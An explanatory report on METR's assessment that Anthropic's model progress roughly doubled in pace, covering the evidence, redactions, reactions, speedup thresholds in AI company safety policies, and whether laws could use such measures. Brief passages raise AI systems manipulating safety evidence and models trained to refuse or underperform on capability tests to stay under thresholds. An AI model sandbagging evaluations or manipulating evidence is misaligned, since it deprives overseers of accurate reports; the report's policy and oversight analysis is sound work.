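Public scores cover only the models companies have released, so they can't show which models a company's staff already use or why the pace of progress changed. METR was able to study both at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. In its November 5 assessment, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

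### Access and terms

The investigation ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR relied entirely on records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

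Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR kept the right to say when this had happened and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed material.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Donations fund METR, but it relies on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect this in the future. But it has criticized Anthropic before. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

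One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the person's work. One person can have a lot of influence on such a small team, but someone who has declined an offer has less reason to please the company than someone still hoping for one.

Partway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Dropping it doesn't affect the estimate of how fast the models are improving. Anthropic has itself proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute.

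### What Anthropic's index shows

The published part of METR's case relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses Epoch AI's method to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic adds Epoch AI's public data, but few scores link the two sets, so a model's AECI score is not directly comparable with its public ECI score.

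METR dated each model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. In its main analysis, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

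| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much. One assumption is how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. In the formula behind the ECI, α is smaller when the tasks vary more. A model whose score on a benchmark rises from 30% to 70% has gained 8.5 points of capability if α is 0.2, but 17 points if α is 0.1. Changing this assumption can therefore make recent progress look larger or smaller relative to earlier progress. Brinsa reports that varying it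 produced the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. First, Anthropic's index may understate how fast the company's models were improving before October 2025. If the recent pace is 29 points a year and the true acceleration is 1.4, the earlier pace was about 21 points a year, not 15. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, benchmark scores overstate how capable the competitors' models are, including those models distorts the scale, and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic.

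Outsiders could test these explanations using models that are still available. If competitors tune their models more heavily, Anthropic's older models should do relatively better on new, unpublished tests than on familiar ones. Until someone checks, 1.4 is a serious possibility.

METR's overall judgment also draws on the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR described it only as a range of results that would not surprise it.

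All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. The newest models also score near the top of more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, so fewer tests can be used to compare them.

The index can miss progress in research ability too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased system called Model 2 that was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills. A company could therefore make its models much better at research with little effect on the index METR used.

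### A jump or a faster pace

A single unusually good model can look like an acceleration. Suppose a company's models usually gain 15 points a year, and one year it also trains a much larger model that adds another 10. That year's gain is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but the next year's gain will be 15 again. Mythos Preview could have been such a model, since it scored far above Anthropic's earlier ones.

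The public data can't easily rule out a one-time jump, because Anthropic's speedup in Epoch AI's scores depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5. Unreleased models help because they add scores from after the possible jump. If Mythos Preview had been a one-time gain, those scores should rise from its level at the old pace. Mowshowitz finds that they rise faster, and that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

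dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways to see how much the result depends on the lines that METR chose. A jump alone fits poorly, but a jump followed by a steeper line fits quite well. The later line is then 1.63 times as steep as the one before Mythos. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

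The choice of models also matters here. Without the Mythos models, Anthropic's recent scores rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 points for the Mythos models. These two rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests the smaller models may be catching up by learning from the larger ones' outputs, which would be a temporary effect. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

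A jump is also compatible with METR's confident finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A company can increase its training compute at a steady rate and still put an unusually large share of it into one model. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it.

Redrawing the chart can't correct for the baseline period METR chose. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. This pattern fits nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic was late to get the gains from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. More scores from unreleased models would show how long the faster pace lasts, but not what caused it.

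### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

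A share of 80% can be converted into a progress multiplier if the causes of the acceleration multiply together. AI's part of a doubling is then 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, which agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The result depends on both of METR's estimates:

| Total acceleration | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.23× | 1.14× |
| 1.4× | 1.31× | 1.18× |
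| 2× | 1.74× | 1.41× |
| 3× | 2.41× | 1.73× |

The range from 1.14 to 2.41 is wide enough to include most estimates from other methods. For example, Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code implied that overall progress was about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The comparison is rough because Kwa's baseline was no AI, while METR's was a period when AI was already helping a little.

The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Agents could plausibly speed up progress this way, because they affect which experiments get run as well as how fast the code gets written. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mention hiring and a third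 who favors a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

METR also reports informal Slack polls from October, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they estimated a 12-fold speedup from Anthropic's strongest internal model. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Staff had reported about a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in March, but we can't conclude from the two results that the true gain tripled, because the March question was about productivity and METR's was about speed. People may also judge their speed by the work that AI does best.

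METR's 80% conflicts with Tadepalli's estimate, which puts AI's share below half because of extra experiment compute. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then AI indirectly caused the purchase, but the company would still have progressed more slowly without the chips. Anyone using the 80% figure would need to know how METR counts this case.

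METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could soon. Most of the effect in October 2026 therefore came from AI helping people. This fits Anthropic's finding that AI did none of the company's research tasks autonomously in August.

### What readers must take on trust

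Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

The missing evidence affects some findings more than others. Outsiders can partly test the 1.9-fold figure, as dprkay did, because METR published a chart of scores and anyone can run benchmarks on the released models. They have much less evidence for checking AI's 80% share or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so they can't tell whether METR weighed the evidence for either one well. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

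But full publication might not settle the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. This is a reason to treat the 80% as an informed guess even if you trust METR completely.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help competitors. This is believable, since any competitor would like to know which training methods had improved most, but the redactions also let Anthropic decide what the public may see about it. A second outside group with the same access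 could check how METR interpreted the evidence without revealing the evidence to competitors.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why access matters. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

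METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Chan and Huamani note that METR's investigation took place as Anthropic prepared for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Evidence of faster progress could help sell shares, and the company chose which supporting details to release. But a company that wanted mainly to impress investors would have had little reason to understate its acceleration in August. METR also chose the conclusions itself, and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. That makes it less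 likely that METR's expectations biased its findings. Given the stock offering, it is more reasonable to ask for the unreleased evidence than to dismiss the published findings.

### Reactions

The assessment led several forecasters to expect powerful AI much sooner. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, implies superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the recent acceleration is real, that AI caused most of it, and that the next improvements won't be much harder to find.

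Lifland and colleagues found that AI was speeding up progress as much as their AI 2027 scenario had projected it would five months later. Before METR's findings, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group for a superhuman AI researcher, one of the scenario's milestones, and even he gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

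Tom Davidson of Forethought had also expected a smaller speedup. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. Continued acceleration depends on how strongly improvements in models speed up further research. A large speedup today suggests that this feedback is stronger than he had believed, but it could weaken if ideas become harder to find.

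These forecasts all start from METR's estimates, so they do not independently confirm its findings. If the true acceleration is 1.4, or if hiring and experiment compute explain more of it than METR believes, there is much less reason to shorten the forecasts.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who built the conversion from labor uplift to AI progress used in earlier sections, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates imply a speedup of 1.74, but a total acceleration of 1.4 with 80% due to AI would put the speedup from AI just above the top of Greenblatt's range. Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing rapid acceleration. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

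The strongest complaints were about the withheld evidence. Brinsa argues that the public was given a conclusion it could not check, and that delays in disclosure become more serious as AI helps build its successors. A company may already be using one model to develop the next while outsiders are still studying the previous release. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if they were necessary for publication. But he supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence.

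## Speedup thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy calls for further precautions when the company's pace doubles, so whether it has really doubled matters for more than forecasting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted similar conditions. All three commitments are voluntary.

### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, includes a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields such as energy and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. The company considers AI research easier to assess, and faster AI progress could bring on the other dangers sooner.

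Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, the company's staff "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Three conditions apply to this second case:

- The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI.
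- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would make in two. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of progress at the old rate.

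Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which with Redwood Research's constants would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In March 2025 the company split the policy's threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place.

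On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The July version has no entry-level threshold.

Anthropic also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training past a certain level unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The old commitment was weaker than it looked, since *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, notes that Anthropic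 could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

The February version defined acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the pace of progress. Staff had just estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which would have put the company well past a threshold based on productivity.

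The July version also changes the baseline to the fastest earlier pace. On Epoch AI's public index, the industry's pace had nearly doubled by 2025 compared with its pace before April 2024, mostly without AI's help. The new baseline avoids this false alarm but makes the threshold harder to reach. On the same index, a doubling would now mean 31 points a year instead of about 17.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

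The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This describes added labor rather than faster progress, and OpenAI attached no number to it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the company can sustain that pace for several months.

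The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from full automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The faster of the expected pace and the best past pace, both without much AI help | Progress in 2024 | Historical rates, with no period given |
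| Multiple | 2 | 5 | No number |
| Duration of the faster pace | None given | Several months | None given |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the speedup | Use of the model causes the speedup |
| Who decides | CEO and responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, with a board committee able to overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
| Main consequence | Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report; delay only in some cases | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger recommended security and a review of the case for safety |

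OpenAI's policy sets the most severe consequence, but also the highest speedup multiple. With Redwood Research's constants, a fivefold pace requires a labor uplift of about 34, compared with 5.3 for a doubling. OpenAI's models could improve four times as fast as in 2024 without meeting this part of the definition. The 2024 baseline is also imprecise because, by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled during that year.

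Google DeepMind has not committed to a numerical speedup threshold, so it can act on a small acceleration. That also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the company should have acted and didn't.

### The August 2026 risk report

Of the three companies' thresholds, only Anthropic's has had a detailed public test. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15, including two it had not released. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its best internal benchmarks could no longer keep up with its models.

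Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs that automated research was accelerating. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, not because research was going faster.

METR judged that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk and that they might already have crossed this early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a model can speed up research without being likely to cause a catastrophe itself, and an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

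METR published its review 16 weeks after the date the report covered. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months. METR had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but said this work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic then addressed the question in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported in late October that the filing included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the first week of November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic had stated in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in an S-1, so "may" is weak evidence of what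 Anthropic's leaders believed, but the statement is still a notable change from August.

The filing also shows why the company might be reluctant to slow down at the threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He notes that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's most direct public reply to those findings came from McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, who makes the judgment calls about what the policy means. Brinsa quotes him as saying that the size of AI's effect was hard to determine, which leaves open whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, stating whether it believes it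 has crossed the relevant thresholds, and the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

### What the dispute turned on

Because the definition uses the words "observe or expect", an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. METR's main estimate of the observed acceleration, 1.9, is just short of a doubling. But if Anthropic expects its next models to raise the pace to 2, it already meets this part of the definition. Anthropic came close to saying it expects this when it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must come. Because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for a future model, outsiders have little evidence for judging what the company expects.

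Anthropic also doesn't specify whose progress counts. The industry's public models show no doubling since September 2024. Anthropic's released models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, but Mowshowitz thinks this is much harder to argue once the company's unreleased models are included. If the purpose is to warn of danger, unreleased models should count because they help build the next ones. But then only Anthropic and the people it gives access can check the result.

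A capability index may also be the wrong measure. A company could use a model like Model 2, which improved far more at research than on Anthropic's index, for months before its aggregate score changed much.

The choice of baseline alone could decide whether the threshold is met. METR's baseline is an average over the period before October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's best stretch of three model generations was 10% faster than that average, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. The baseline is also supposed to exclude significant help from AI, but staff were already using AI in 2025. If AI sped up progress in that period by 5%, removing its contribution raises the figure from 1.9 to 2.0.

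Anthropic must also compare its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without AI's help, which could have risen since 2025. If the company's extra chips alone would have made progress 25% faster, its models would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before to meet the definition. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but nobody outside the company can say how much experiment compute it had planned to add.

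Although attribution is the hardest quantity to measure, the attribution requirement is the easiest part of the definition to satisfy. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration clearly makes it plausible that AI is a substantial cause. Even Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might be enough, since a cause can be substantial without being the main one. The policy also doesn't require AI to double the pace by itself. However, the policy is not entirely consistent about how likely AI's role must be. It introduces the acceleration case as one whose causes "likely" relate to automation, but the detailed test requires only that this be "plausible".

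Cotra's reading is stronger for October than for July. By October, METR's central judgment was that the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic was telling investors that the threshold might be imminent, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. The best remaining argument that the threshold had not yet been reached is that Anthropic's fastest earlier period of progress was well above METR's average. Anthropic could test this by publishing its index scores for each earlier model generation, along with the pace it would have expected without AI.

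Mowshowitz doubts that such readings will much affect what companies do. He expects an AI company whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects a company to take precautions with an obviously risky model that doesn't meet the definition. He would prefer companies to honor a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, since the point of setting one in advance is to prevent rationalization later.

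### What follows from crossing the threshold

When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's clearest duty is to get outside review of certain risk reports, but it does not have to pause. If a risk report covers such a model, and the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticize the company freely.

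METR's review of the August report already provided part of this, but covered only the section on automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's mission, can request an outside review even when the company has not crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In that case, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay development as needed. The promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI also reports rapid automation of its research, so Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacks clear evidence of such a lead. Anthropic has also committed to following its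 own recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

Under those recommendations, a developer past the threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe, that its own executives could not misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. By then, AI may have done much of the research behind these arguments, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether an AI system has manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

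Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for threats. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. It describes such goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Enforcement is almost entirely internal. The CEO and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Their decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz finds in the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

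Anthropic's employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. Under the policy, only Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed, though METR can publish its disagreement. Anthropic recommends a different arrangement for the industry, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

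## Whether a law could use any of these measures

If Congress or a state put a speedup threshold into law, a regulator or a court would decide whether a company had crossed it, and the company could contest the definition, the data and the arithmetic. A threshold that works as a voluntary promise, like Anthropic's doubling rule, could therefore fail as a legal requirement.

### What a trigger needs

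For a court to apply a phrase like "twice as productive", the law must specify what counts as output, whose output to measure and which period to compare it with. The data must also arrive early enough for the legal duty to make a difference, which means within weeks at a company that trains a new model every few months. Someone outside the company must be able to check the figure, including for unreleased models. The measure should also be hard to manipulate, because the company will have a reason to keep it low.

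A law needs to separate AI's effect from that of chips and hiring if it aims to keep people in control of research, but not if it aims to give institutions time to respond. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Concerns about "adaptation lag", a widening gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions can respond, came up in 17 of the interviews. Faster progress widens that gap whatever its cause, so a law meant to protect the time to respond can rely on a measure of overall speed.

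Any trigger will also sometimes be wrong. A false alarm restricts a company needlessly, and a miss leaves the public unprotected. Many false alarms are acceptable if the only consequence is an extra report, but few are if the consequence is a halt to research.

Field's interviewees were split on what thresholds should bring in the government. One difficulty is that a more precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. The five kinds of measure compare as follows:

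| Measure | Clear definition | Timely | Outsiders can check it | Hard to manipulate | Isolates AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task speedup from trials | Yes | No | Yes | Only if auditors pick the tasks | Yes, on those tasks |
| Staff surveys | Only with fixed wording | Yes | Barely | No | Only in respondents' opinion |
| Share of research work | Only with a fixed task list | Yes | With access to logs | No | Shows use, not effect |
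| Agent test scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Shows capability, not effect |
| Pace of progress | Only with a fixed index and baseline | No | With access to unreleased models | Partly | No |

### Trials and staff surveys

Trials are the strongest way to measure what AI causes, because they assign AI use at random. A law could fix the worst flaw in METR's follow-up trial, in which developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An employer can require developers to take part, and an auditor could pick tasks at random from the company's queue. Precision would not be a big obstacle, since even the wider confidence interval in that trial stopped well short of the 50% cut in task time that a doubling of speed would mean.

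The bigger problem is that a task speedup can be large when the pace of AI progress has barely changed. In the earlier example, coding four times faster made overall progress only about 13% faster. A law triggered by a twofold task speedup would restrict that company. Trials are also slow, and by the time one ends, the company may have replaced the models tested.

A company could stay under the law's threshold by submitting tasks in old, familiar code, where AI tends to help less. An auditor would prevent this by selecting the tasks at random, unless the company could choose which teams count as research.

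Surveys are much faster. A company can question its staff within a week of giving them a new model, and the staff can consider their whole job, including choosing experiments. Surveys are therefore useful as an early hint, but they are probably the weakest of the five measures as a legal trigger. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but at most 2 for value, so the choice of question would decide whether a twofold threshold was met.

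A company could therefore stay under the threshold without anyone lying, either by asking staff about value or by asking them before they had learned to use a new model well. Employees who own shares would also know that high answers could delay the next product.

Field recommends two ways to use what staff know without quantifying it. Congress could question chief executives and senior researchers under oath. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI, could run regular anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Either could prompt an investigation, even if no court would accept an average of opinions as proof.

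### Work shares and agent tests

The best argument for using AI's share of research work is that the data already exist. Companies log what their AI agents do, and an auditor could sample those logs every week. The share is also directly relevant to human control. If people no longer review most of the research, a government may want to know even if the research has not become faster.

In 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to its announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could request developers' own metrics, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. The bill sets no limit on that amount.

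A company could easily evade a limit on the share of work that AI completes without human review by having an engineer approve every change. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of less than two and a half minutes on each. To test whether such review is real, a law could let auditors plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Even if companies reported this share accurately, it would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

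Agent tests are better suited to enforcement. An outside evaluator can set fixed tasks, repeat the tests and finish before a company starts using a model. The tests also give earlier warning than a measured speedup, because a model must be able to do research before it can accelerate it. The Whitesides bill would require federal pre-deployment evaluations of whether a model can do AI research by itself, and Field wants CAISI to run its own time-horizon benchmark. Amodei has also called for mandatory testing that covers automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

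A law that relied on a test score would still have to deal with very wide margins of error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the legal threshold had been 24 hours, the company and the regulator could have disagreed about whether the model exceeded it, each citing part of that interval.

A company could lower its score by submitting the model without its best supporting software, limiting the evaluator's budget or training the model to refuse research tasks. Evaluators would need the company's own tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse research tasks. They would also have to keep the test tasks secret so that companies couldn't train on them. But a company facing a halt would want to see the test it had failed. A court could let the company's experts examine the test tasks confidentially, and the evaluator would then have to replace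 those tasks.

### The pace of progress

The pace of progress comes closest to what most people mean by AI speeding up AI research. It includes everything a company does, so gains from better ideas count as much as gains from faster coding. Anthropic's policy shows that a company can define a doubling in that pace, and METR's investigation shows that outsiders can try to measure one.

The definition depends heavily on the baseline, though. Suppose one company's models used to gain 10 index points a year and now gain 20, while a rival's used to gain 18 and now gain 34. Only the slower company has doubled its pace. An absolute limit, such as 30 points a year for every company, would avoid this. But the points are arbitrary units, and a change to the benchmarks could move a company across the limit.

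If the law instead compares each company with its own fastest earlier period, a company could avoid triggering it by accelerating gradually. It could speed up by a factor of 1.5, hold that pace until it became the new baseline, and speed up by 1.5 again. It would then be moving 2.25 times as fast as it did originally, without ever having doubled its fastest earlier pace. Leaving periods with substantial AI help out of the baseline, as Anthropic does, prevents this but requires the regulator to decide how much AI helped in each period.

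Model dates are another weak point. METR dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it. If a law used that rule, a company could give a new model to all its researchers, keep it from everyone else, and delay the official date by months. A better rule would date a model from its first use in research. The company could still avoid detection by a general index if it built a specialized research model like Anthropic's Model 2.

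### A twofold threshold and an estimate of 1.9

Suppose a law applies once a company's models improve more than twice as fast as in a fixed earlier period. The best evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is 1.9 times with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a probability distribution, which it strictly is not, gives a rough idea of the odds that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

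If the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9 and has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 2.8, it has about a 40% chance of exceeding the threshold of 2. This treats the upper half of the distribution as normal on a logarithmic scale, where one standard deviation is ln(2.8/1.9)/1.96 ≈ 0.2. The threshold is ln(2/1.9) ≈ 0.05 above the estimate of 1.9, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

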